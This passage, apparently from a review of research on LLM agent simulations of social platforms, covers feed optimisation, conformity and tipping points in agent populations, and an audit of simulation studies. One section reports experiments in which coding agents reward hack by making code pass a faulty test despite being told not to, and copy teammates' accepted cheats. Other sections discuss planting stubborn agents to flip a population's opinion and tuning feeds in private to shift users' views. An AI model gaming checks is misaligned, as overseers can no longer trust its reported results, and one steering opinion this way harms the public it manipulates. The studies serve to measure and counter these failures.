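Each run with 500 users took several hours, and real platforms have millions of users. van Duijn and colleagues describe large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent. Designers of the larger systems have made different trade-offs.

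| System | Agents | How it saves computing |
|---|---|---|
| Larooij and Törnberg's platform | 500 | One user acts at a time |
| AgentSociety | More than 10,000 | Many processors share the work, and designers control behaviour more strictly |
| OASIS | Up to 1 million | Most agents are inactive at any moment |
| LLM archetypes | 8.4 million | Everyone of the same type shares one set of answers |
| Light Society | 1 billion | A small neural network imitates the language model |

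AgentSociety places its agents in a simulated environment, where they have had about 5 million interactions. Its developers have used it to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, built a simulator that can imitate either X or Reddit, mainly by swapping the exposure rule. The Reddit version ranks posts by a score that Reddit has made public:

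$$h = \log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,1)\big) + \operatorname{sign}(u-d)\,\frac{t-t_0}{45000},$$

where $u$ and $d$ are upvotes and downvotes, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds and $t_0$ is a fixed date in 2005. Since 45,000 seconds are 12.5 hours, a post with a net 10 upvotes ties with one that is 12.5 hours older and has 100. If a post has more downvotes than upvotes, the sign turns negative and the post drops below everything else.

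This rule may have affected one of the best-known OASIS results. When a comment started with a single dislike, agents left it with a low score, whereas people in an earlier experiment tended to raise its score. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow the herd more than humans do. But if the score also determined which comments agents saw, a comment with one dislike started at the bottom, and agents may never have read it and so had no chance to raise its score.

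The million-agent run of OASIS used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and took up to a week on 24 powerful processors. It covered 60 steps of three minutes each, and an ordinary agent had a 1 per cent chance of acting at each step, so about 55 per cent of the million never did anything ($0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$). The designers also drew age, personality and profession independently, which allows implausible combinations such as teenage surgeons. They checked OASIS against 198 real cascades of posts on Twitter. The simulated spread was off by about 30 per cent, and the chains of reposts were too short. Those cascades involved only 100 to 700 users each, so the check is weak evidence of accuracy with a million agents.

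The archetype method saves computing by querying the language model about types of people rather than each person individually. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, used it to simulate all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the Covid pandemic. For each combination of traits such as age and income, they asked the model the same question three times, such as whether to go to work. If two of the three answers were yes, each resident of that type went to work with a probability of two-thirds. Simulating one decision for the whole city took about 400 queries.

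The resulting changes in employment correlated positively with the real ones in three of the city's five boroughs. Archetypes also forecast unemployment better than 300 individual LLM agents scaled up to the city's size, with an average squared error of 25 against 57. Agents following simple fixed rules had an error of 41, so a complete population of crude agents was better here than a small sample of sophisticated ones. That is plausible for an epidemic, because its spread depends on who meets whom. The approach is less helpful for studying opinions, because two residents of the same type differ only by chance and neither can persuade the other with an argument.

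*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the simulation further. Its system, Light Society, draws on 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, so about 100,000 agents share each profile. An agent can agree, disagree or be neutral about a statement. The best-connected fifth of agents are influencers, and only the other agents can change their opinions. A small neural network, trained on the language model's answers, replaces most calls to the model.

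In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions followed similar curves whether the small network handled none of the exchanges or all of them. Repeated runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01 per cent, but the results could still be consistently wrong, like those of the repeated surveys on plant-based meat. For example, in one simulation half the influencers disagreed that AI automation will cause mass unemployment and the rest were neutral. The population drifted towards neutral, and Guan and colleagues infer that it already leaned towards agreeing. Because the followers' starting opinions were random, that leaning may have come from the language model.

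### What changes as a population grows

Even if every agent stayed equally realistic, a larger society could behave differently. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, offer a way to predict this before anyone pays for a large run. They split the effect of a social mechanism, such as gossip, into how often it reaches a decision and how much it then changes it:

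$$E(N) = \sum_j q_j(N)\,\Delta_j(N) + \text{interactions}.$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $j$ indexes the routes by which information travels, $q_j$ is the share of decisions that route $j$ reaches, and $\Delta_j$ is the change it makes to those decisions. If gossip reaches three-quarters of decisions and makes agents 40 percentage points less likely to help a cheat in those cases, its total effect is a drop of 30 percentage points.

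Wu and Xiao ran a test with simple rule-following agents in which each victim of a cheat told four others at random. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions informed by gossip fell from 75 per cent to 1.3 per cent, and cheats went almost unpunished. The agents reacted to gossip exactly as before but rarely heard any. When a public record replaced gossip, it informed about 93 per cent of decisions even in the large population.

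Gossip stopped working at a population size proportional to the number of agents each report reached multiplied by how long the report lasted, so if reports last twice as long, gossip works in a population twice as large. This held when agents had unlimited memory, but not in an earlier version where they could hold only twenty reports. With LLM agents, gossip led to ten punishments in a group of 8 but reached none of 945 decisions in a group of 64.

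Population size made no detectable difference when a prompt gave only the number of agents who had complained about someone, but it did when the prompt added the percentage. Five complaints are 12.5 per cent of a group of 40 but 0.5 per cent of a group of 1,000. A designer who changes how a platform displays complaints can therefore change whether a result from a small simulation holds in a large one.

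Larooij and Törnberg's result needs the same kind of check, since ten posts are a far smaller sample of a platform with millions of users. The gossip experiment also bears on human agency. Eight neighbours can warn one another about a dishonest builder by talking, but people in a large city need a review site, and whoever runs the site controls which warnings they see.

### Choosing a feed by simulation

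Researchers have begun to use simulations to decide which changes to try on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, used OASIS to look for ways of getting people to read more reliable news. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real Twitter posts. With an ordinary feed, 1.1 per cent of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows went to news. Replacing two of the posts with news raised this share to 7.6 per cent, and replacing four raised it to 12 per cent. It was 15 per cent when two news posts seemed to come from celebrities, and 40.8 per cent when two news posts were at or near the top of the feed.

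Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news with the result of an earlier experiment on people, and found that the two effects had the same direction and a similar size relative to the amount of news added. They did not make this comparison for moving news to the top of the feed, which had by far the largest effect. Agents and people may both favour the top, but for different reasons and perhaps to different degrees. An agent receives all 40 posts in a single prompt, so the top of the feed is the start of a long text, whereas a person sees the top first and may never scroll down.

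In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) let software learn which posts to show in a feed. They first trained a small language model on the posts and actions of real Twitter users. Agents using this model chose the same type of action as the real user 66 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent before training and 36 per cent for random choice. The researchers then added a bandit, a program that learns by trial and error. It shows a post to a simulated user, turns the reaction into a reward, and gradually favours choices that bring higher rewards, while still trying some whose rewards are uncertain.

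To encourage exchanges between opposing sides, they used a reward of roughly this form:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{|s_{\text{author}} - s_{\text{reader}}|}{2} \times \text{engagement} \times \text{civility}.$$

The stance $s$ on the topic, legislation against abortion, runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bandit gets no reward when author and reader already agree, and a smaller reward when the reader's reply is toxic. Huang and colleagues compared their bandit with two standard ones, ε-greedy and UCB.

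| How the program chose posts | Exchanges between opposing sides | Toxicity | Average stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 4% | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| ε-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.184 |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.376 |

PolicySim produced the most exchanges and the least toxicity. It also moved the average user from almost neutral to noticeably in favour of the legislation, although it was not rewarded for doing so. UCB produced nearly as many exchanges and hardly moved the average stance, but it produced more toxicity. The spread of stances barely changed under PolicySim, from 0.47 to 0.48. Huang and colleagues cite a smaller spread as a sign of greater diversity, but a smaller spread would mean less diversity.

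The shift may reflect manipulation, or some users may have met good arguments for the first time. It could also come from the choice of posts or the language model's leanings, and the average doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In a separate test, the bandit adjusted how visible each user's posts were and cut the spread of a false claim from 40 to 24 per cent. Most people would welcome that, as long as they trusted whoever decided what was false.

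### Who can rehearse on a copy of the public

Companies usually compare feeds with an A/B test, which shows one version to some real users and another to the rest. Huang and colleagues object that this reveals harm only after it has happened. They are right that simulation could spare users some bad experiments. If a feed would spread a dangerous medical rumour, it is much better to discover this with 1,000 agents than with real users.

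But simulation can help companies steer people with feeds as well as messages, because the bandit works with any reward. If a company rewarded the bandit for moving the average stance on a tax, it would search for a feed that did so, and someone running an influence campaign could select messages in the same way. Real users in an A/B test can notice that something is wrong, complain to a journalist or close their accounts. Simulated agents can't do any of this for them, so a company could discard a thousand versions in private and release the one that worked. Its users would have no say over the reward, and would probably mistake a shift in opinion around them for an ordinary change in public mood.

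Platform owners would gain the most from these simulations. Anyone can download the code for OASIS, PolicySim or Larooij and Törnberg's platform, but simulating users convincingly requires data about them. Huang and colleagues worked with tweets from 2020. A platform has years of records, often including what people looked at without reacting, and can check each forecast against what its users do next. Only the platform can then show users the feed that performed best in simulation. If university researchers warned that a feed shifted opinions among their agents, the company could reply that its own, better simulation showed no shift, and outsiders could not check this claim.

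As a partial remedy, *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) suggests that independent researchers test designs on simulated platforms with paid, consenting participants. Cornell's Truman platform already works this way, and language models could make the posts on such platforms more realistic. Such experiments could show whether PolicySim's shift in stance also occurs in people, but they are expensive, and having platforms help pay for them, as proposed, would give the platforms some influence over which designs researchers test. A cheaper step would be to require any company that tunes a feed by simulation to publish the reward it used and the side effects it measured. Outsiders can see the shift in PolicySim only because Huang and colleagues reported the average stance, which they had not set out to change.

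## How majorities shift the opinions of agent populations

The feeds in the last section changed which posts an agent read. Other researchers leave out the posts and show each agent little more than the other agents' choices, to test how far agreement alone can shift its opinion. Under some conditions, a population settles on an opinion that most of its members would reject if they saw the others evenly split, and it keeps that opinion after the agents that pushed for it are gone.

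### Fifty agents and two opinions

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". A scheduler picks an agent at random and shows it the opinions of the other 49, listed in random order and under random names. The agent must then reply with the opinion it wants to support. It gets no arguments, persona or memory, and isn't shown its own previous answer.

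The state of the population is a single number, the collective opinion

$$m = \frac{N_a - N_b}{N},$$

with $N_a$ agents on opinion A, $N_b$ on opinion B and $N$ in all. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if they divide evenly. With 15 agents on A and 35 on B, $m$ is −0.4.

De Marzo and colleagues then measured how often an agent picks A at each value of $m$. They did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and almost all the results fit the same S-shaped curve:

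$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures conformity. When it is zero, agents answer at random, and the higher it is, the more closely they follow the majority. The number $h$ is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours A. A leaning of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 0.1 in $m$, or five agents out of 50.

In the voter model from the first section, a person copies a random neighbour and so joins a 60 per cent majority 60 per cent of the time. An agent with $\beta = 2$ and no leaning joins a 60 per cent majority 69 per cent of the time and an 80 per cent majority 92 per cent of the time, so majorities tend to grow.

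The curve also appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and with an outside field. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses the same form for debating language models and adds random noise, which has less effect as the group grows.

### When a majority outlasts the agents' own leaning

Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the model leans towards A, either slightly ($h = 0.1$) or more strongly ($h = 0.3$). The population drifts towards A when the chance that the next agent picks A exceeds A's current share, and towards B when it is lower.

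| Share supporting A now | Chance that the next agent picks A, $h = 0.1$ | Chance that the next agent picks A, $h = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 0% | 3% | 6% |

With the slight leaning, an evenly split population moves towards A until about 99 per cent favour it. But if everyone starts on B, the next agent picks A only 3 per cent of the time. The population then settles at about 3.5 per cent for A ($m \approx -0.93$), or about two agents in a group of 50, where the chance of picking A equals the share who already favour it. Support for A would have to reach 40 per cent by luck before the population tended to move towards A. With the stronger leaning, the chance of picking A is higher than A's share in every row, so the population moves to A from any starting point.

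The boundary between these two cases follows from the curve. A population is at rest when

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)].$$

With the slight leaning, this equation has three solutions: a resting point near each end and the turning point at 40 per cent. As $h$ grows, the resting point on B and the turning point approach each other, and they vanish when they meet. At that moment the curve on the right only just touches the straight line on the left, so both have a slope of 1:

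$$\beta(1-m^2) = 1, \qquad m = -\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

Solving the resting condition for $h$ gives $h = \operatorname{artanh}(m)/\beta - m$, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in this value of $m$ gives the strongest leaning that a majority for B can survive:

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same formula in their Methods, and it applies only if $\beta$ is above 1. For $\beta = 2$ it gives $0.707 - 0.441 \approx 0.27$, so a majority for B survives a leaning of 0.1 but not one of 0.3. The formula assumes a very large population. In a small one, a chance run of choices can eventually overturn the majority.

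Real models showed both patterns. When agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" and started evenly split, they always moved to the first. When 35 of the 50 agents started on the second, some runs ended on the first and others on the second. When 45 did, almost every run stayed on the second. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents always settled on renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues also tested each model on 20 random pairs of opinions, starting with 95 per cent of agents opposed to the model's leaning. The formula separated the populations that kept the starting majority's opinion from those that returned to the model's leaning.

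More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini at its minimum reasoning setting). These are shares of a hand-picked list, which includes euthanasia twice and a choice between pizza and pasta. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. All five wordings of the prompt produced the S-shape, but changing the wording could move a pair across the boundary. More fundamentally, a prompt containing only other agents' opinions may create the conformity that the experiment is meant to measure.

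De Marzo and colleagues call a population "misaligned" when it settles on the side opposite to its leaning. "Reversed" would be more accurate, because "misaligned" usually means that an AI system acts against the values or intentions of the people it should serve. A group that leans towards cats and settles on dogs doesn't do that. People disagree about gender classification, and the experiment doesn't show that Gemma's leaning is the aligned one. If a model leaned towards a harmful view, a population whose majority kept it away from that view would also count as misaligned.

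The narrower finding still matters, because testing one agent doesn't show what 50 will say together. Suppose a council asks 50 agents whether to close a street to cars, and 48 say yes. Agents with $\beta = 2$ would give the same result even if they leaned slightly towards no, as long as yes had a large enough early lead. Shown an even split, those agents would say no 60 per cent of the time, so the council would mostly have learned which answer got ahead first.

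### Stubborn agents and tipping points

An early lead can also be planted by someone who adds agents that never change their answer. Let $z$ be the number of these stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones. The ordinary agents see both kinds in their list, so they respond to the combined opinion,

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m_{\text{tot}}+h)], \qquad m_{\text{tot}} = \frac{m + zs}{1+z},$$

where $s$ is 1 if the stubborn agents support A and −1 if they support B. Take 50 ordinary agents with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, settled on A. Solving the equations shows that they hold out against 14 stubborn supporters of B but tip over with 15. If those 15 then leave, the population stays on B, because that majority can now sustain itself. Six stubborn supporters of A would bring it back, since the model's leaning helps them.

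This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The agents have no memory, but the list of their current opinions preserves the effect of earlier pressure. To measure hysteresis, De Marzo and colleagues gradually shifted from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other, then back. The population flipped at different points in the two directions, on average close to where the equations predicted. Part of the gap between the two points may be due to delay. The researchers allowed 50 steps at each new setting before measuring. If a step is one agent's choice, as elsewhere in their Methods, more than a third of the agents had not yet answered under the new setting.

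A cleaner test is to remove the stubborn agents and see whether the change lasts. On the gender question, 35 of them tipped 50 ordinary agents, who did not return to their earlier opinion after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The abstract refers to "small numbers of adversarial agents", but the 35 made up 41 per cent of that combined population. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10 per cent sufficed in some cases. Such low figures should be read cautiously, because a population may tip easily when it is returning to the opinion its model tends towards, as with the six agents above.

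An attacker may also need fewer agents than the equations suggest, because an agent is influenced by the share of opinions it sees. If agents read posts, five stubborn accounts that post three times as often as everyone else have as much influence as 15 that post at the normal rate. Banning them afterwards would not undo the effect. An operator who notices that opinion has shifted can reset the agents to an even split and ask them again, which nobody can do with a human public.

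Whether a population has a tipping point depends on how its agents hold opinions. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents hold graded beliefs, which a formula updates by weighted averaging. Raising the share of committed agents from 5 to 40 per cent shifted the majority smoothly on every model. The formula makes tipping mathematically impossible, so the result confirms the design more than it shows how language models behave. Still, it suggests that forcing agents to choose between two labels helps produce sudden flips.

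Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight fairly small models revise a probability after reading another agent's view. Across 73,080 exchanges, the models often did not average the two views, and sometimes moved away from the other agent's. Dhayalkar then used the measured rules to simulate 10,000 agents. Who was connected to whom explained almost none of the variation in the outcome, which depended on the wording of messages and on each model's own drift. For example, a drift of half a percentage point per exchange would take a group's average belief from 30 per cent to certainty in 140 exchanges. With four of the eight models, populations became confident of false claims without any attacker.

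Connections matter more when they carry information, so this result need not contradict the bridge example, where the outcome depended entirely on who read whom. Cleo had a repair schedule that nobody else had seen, whereas Dhayalkar's agents exchanged only their positions.

### Conventions among agents that see no majority

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Both players pick a letter from a list of ten. They each gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt describes a game between two players and includes the agent's last five rounds, but it doesn't mention a population.

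A convention is a shared way of naming or doing something that arises from repeated interaction, without instruction. In this simulation, all the agents ended up using the same letter, which took about 15 rounds with three of the four models. Five rounds with different partners gave each agent a small sample of the others' choices, though the agents never saw a tally.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference at the start. Choosing between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first round. It nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared in the third round, when an agent that had played M and then Q, with a mismatch each time, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, also with two mismatches, went back to Q only 45 per cent of the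 time. These choices add more Ms to other agents' memories, which increases the difference.

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that larger groups settle on the same word more reliably. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned the other way. The title's "collective misalignment" means a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group adopts, not behaviour that goes against human values. A developer who tested only one agent or a group of four would miss the reversal.

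Flint Ashery and colleagues also let a population agree on a letter and then added committed agents who always used the other one. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest share, found with Llama 3, was a single agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter they favoured less even without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent, but no single figure applies to agents, because their threshold depends mostly on how strongly the model favours one of the letters.

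Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, but fewer could predict how the game would end. Flint Ashery and colleagues, in their *Reply* (2025), answer that the models misidentified it as a game against a single opponent. If agents had rigidly repeated their first successful choice, different pairs would have stayed on different letters, and no minority could have overturned a convention.

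The reply is convincing for AI populations, since no textbook explains why M should beat Q. The objection is stronger against using the game as evidence about how human customs arise, which Flint Ashery and colleagues say is not their aim.

Conventions among agents could affect people who never see them form. Suppose millions of people let AI assistants arrange their meetings, and the assistants settle on 50 minutes because their proposals happened to match on it more often. Nobody chose that length, but if a user insisted on half an hour, her assistant would fail to agree with everyone else's.

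### Herding on popularity counts

Agents that pick letters have no reason to prefer one over another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose songs, which they can judge. It adapts the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs and some of them could see how often others had downloaded each one. Each agent has a persona with favourite kinds of music. The agent picks four of 48 titles, reads the lyrics and decides which songs to recommend.

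For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the other agents. In each of eight parallel worlds, another 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had. In eight more worlds, the list also put the most recommended songs first. Every world started with no recommendations, so large differences between worlds show how much luck matters.

More agents read a song that has a few early recommendations, and a song can gain more recommendations only if agents read it. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when agents saw counts, and for all 13 when the list was sorted.

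To measure how far a world strayed from independent judgement, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)},$$

where $p(i)$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations in that world and $q(i)$ its share among independent agents. $D$ is zero if the shares are the same. The models' average was nine times the human figure with counts alone and four times with a sorted list. Humans also recovered. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later choices matched independent taste better than earlier ones, whereas the models showed no consistent improvement.

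The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to songs by real bands, while the agents read AI-written lyrics. If the lyrics differed less in quality than the songs did, the agents had less reason to favour the better ones. Hashemi and colleagues say a matched experiment with people is needed.

Models that reason before answering strayed much less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with a sorted list. More capable models were generally less prone to herding, but in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, larger models tended to conform more. The difference may lie in the information the agents had. A capable model can follow a list of opinions more faithfully when it has nothing else, and can make better use of the lyrics when it has them. Reasoning may also explain some of the difference, since De Marzo and colleagues ran their models with little or none.

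Agents may agree in public even when their instructions give them a different private opinion. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss policies such as a return to the office, and told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of these 16 did not oppose it in public. The prompt also told them that they seemed to be in the minority and wanted to fit in, but without those lines the figures were still 52 to 92 per cent. Neutral remarks counted as conforming, so some of the measured conformity is caution.

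YS then had one agent dissent openly and ask whether anyone else felt the same. With seven of the eight models, this greatly increased opposition in at most 26 per cent of the discussions. Among people, one open dissenter can sometimes set off a rapid change, so a company that tested an unpopular rule on such agents might wrongly conclude that its staff would put up with it.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

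In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that copied behavior people had forbidden. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave coding agents problems with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

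Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94 per cent of them cheated. Both figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the 17 experiments.

Adding one line to the record, saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. But rejection did not stop all the cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

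In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after reading a record with unlabeled entries in which only one of six teammates had cheated, so they were not simply following a majority. The five honest teammates had written code that failed the faulty test, while the cheater's code passed, and agents could run the tests themselves.

Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. When agents saw no teammate's work but read one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 30 of 68. However, the record also shows agents how to cheat. Among agents working alone, seeing an anonymous piece of cheating code raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 of 60, and crediting the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. Both explanations probably hold, and permission seems to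 matter more.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Warnings worked better before a cheat had been accepted. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

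The habit of cheating only partly carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with the first agent's notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold in other settings. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents running on small open models could pass reward hacking on to stronger commercial ones. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied more often than GPT-5.5 in those tests.

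In Vaid's experiments, people wrote the rule and also set up the automatic check that led the agents to learn to ignore it. A manager who saw a record full of accepted work would have no reason to suspect anything. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

### What agents know about one another

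The experiments differ in how much they tell an agent about the others, and in what else it can use to decide.

| Experiment | What an agent sees of the others | What else it can use |
|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Every agent's current opinion | Only the model's own leaning |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Its partners' letters in the last five rounds | Whether each round earned points |
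| Hashemi and colleagues | Total recommendations for each song | Lyrics and a persona's taste |
| YS | Everything said in the discussion | A private opinion from the prompt |
| Vaid | Teammates' code, often with a label | The task, the rule and tests it can run |

Agents that know more about the others don't reliably follow them more. The agents in the naming game know the least, yet they reach complete agreement because the game rewards matching. Vaid's agents could check the work but still copied the cheat because it passed. An influence measured in one of these designs therefore can't be treated as a measure of "conformity" in general. De Marzo and colleagues' formula also depends on every agent seeing the full tally. If each agent instead saw a feed of ten random posts, about one in six would see a majority for a view that only 40 per cent hold. *AI agents reshape consensus formation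 in human groups* (2026) reports that people in mixed groups also feel pressure to conform.

Someone who wants several opinions from a panel of agents can record each agent's answer separately before letting them talk. If 48 of 50 agree at the end, she can check how many held that view at the start. Even separate answers are far from independent if the same model writes all of them. Using models from several companies would help only partly, because De Marzo and colleagues found that most of the models they tested lean in similar directions.

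## An audit of 576 simulation studies

Many of the results come from one prompt design and a few language models, and some changed when researchers altered the wording. This matters for validity, the degree to which a simulation's results hold for what its designers say it represents, usually human society. Researchers often test validity only lightly. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on believability, or whether the agents' behaviour looked plausible. The paper also points out that a check on the agents doesn't validate the simulation as a whole. Ben's false belief about the bridge, for example, came from the simulation's exposure rule.

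*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is a much larger audit. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements, which the auditors drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers. In the September 2026 version, they applied the requirements to 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

### Six requirements

| Requirement | What it asks | An example that fails | Studies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
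| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | Agents that differ only in name choose one another as friends | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | One agent reads that ten others chose A, but the researcher made up the ten | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update something between rounds | Each agent rephrases a message once and retains nothing | 83.5% |
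| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | A study of confirmation bias tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell which experiment they are in | The prompt sets out the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook would | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers check claims about people against data on people | Researchers compare agents' friendships only with a mathematical theory | 36.1% |

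Only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six requirements. Another 91.1 per cent clearly failed at least one, and the rest left out information that the auditors needed. Few studies would meet all six even if the failures were unrelated, because multiplying the six pass rates gives about 4 per cent.

Some requirements are also much easier to meet than others. A study passes on profile if its agents have even just a role, such as doctor. It fails on minimal control if three of six language models find anything in the prompt that could steer the agents. The pass rates leave out studies with missing information. The auditors treat these rates as upper bounds because they suspect that more of the studies with unpublished prompts would fail than pass.

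The auditors tested unawareness by giving six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the original instructions and asking what the experiment was about. The models recognised the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases overall and in 84 per cent for games about cooperation and bargaining, which textbooks describe at length. A model that recognises an experiment may be repeating a known result, as Barrie and Törnberg argued about the naming game. Something similar happens with people. The psychologist Martin Orne reported in 1959 that the effect he was studying appeared only in participants who could say what the experimenter expected.

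A model that can name an experiment when asked may not act on that knowledge during the experiment, and the models that took this test are newer than many of those used in the studies. The auditors warn that the problem grows as models improve, because earlier models recognised only 50.8 per cent of the experiments in the pilot review. But the pilot covered 39 papers, so the difference may partly come from the choice of studies.

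### Can language models judge the prompts?

The same six models also judged whether each prompt steered agents towards the expected behaviour. On average they flagged 50.6 per cent of prompts, but Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra 72 per cent.

The auditors compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 studies, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

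Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ averaged 0.49, and individual models ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. If two judges each flag half the prompts, they would agree by chance half the time, so a κ of 0.49 means they agree on about three prompts in four. The human judges were members of the audit team, so they weren't independent.

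The models tended to overcount steering. They often counted a personality trait in a persona as steering when the human judges saw it as ordinary variety. The 50.6 per cent figure is therefore probably somewhat too high for published prompts, and nobody knows how much steering the unpublished ones contain.

### Five experiments, run again

A steering prompt may make no difference to the result, so the auditors reran five published experiments, first as designed and then with the suspected faults removed. Because they chose experiments with complete code, a known violation and a claim about human behaviour, we can't use these five to estimate what share of the 576 studies would have different results without their faults.

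In the fake news experiment, 30 agents discussed a story over 20 rounds after two of them had received a false version of events. The original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should do the same. At the end, 56 per cent of agents believed the story with this instruction, compared with 33 per cent without it. Agents with the instruction repeated it in their reasoning, whereas agents without it asked for independent verification. When the auditors reworded both prompts, the gap shrank from 23 percentage points to 16.

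The social balance experiment tests Fritz Heider's theory about groups of three. A group is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. This version also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original prompt, every agent was told who liked whom and asked whether its next opinion would be positive or negative, and 61 per cent of the groups ended up balanced. When the auditors gave the agents personalities, hid the relationships and let the agents work them out in conversation, the share fell to 34 per cent. An agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both.

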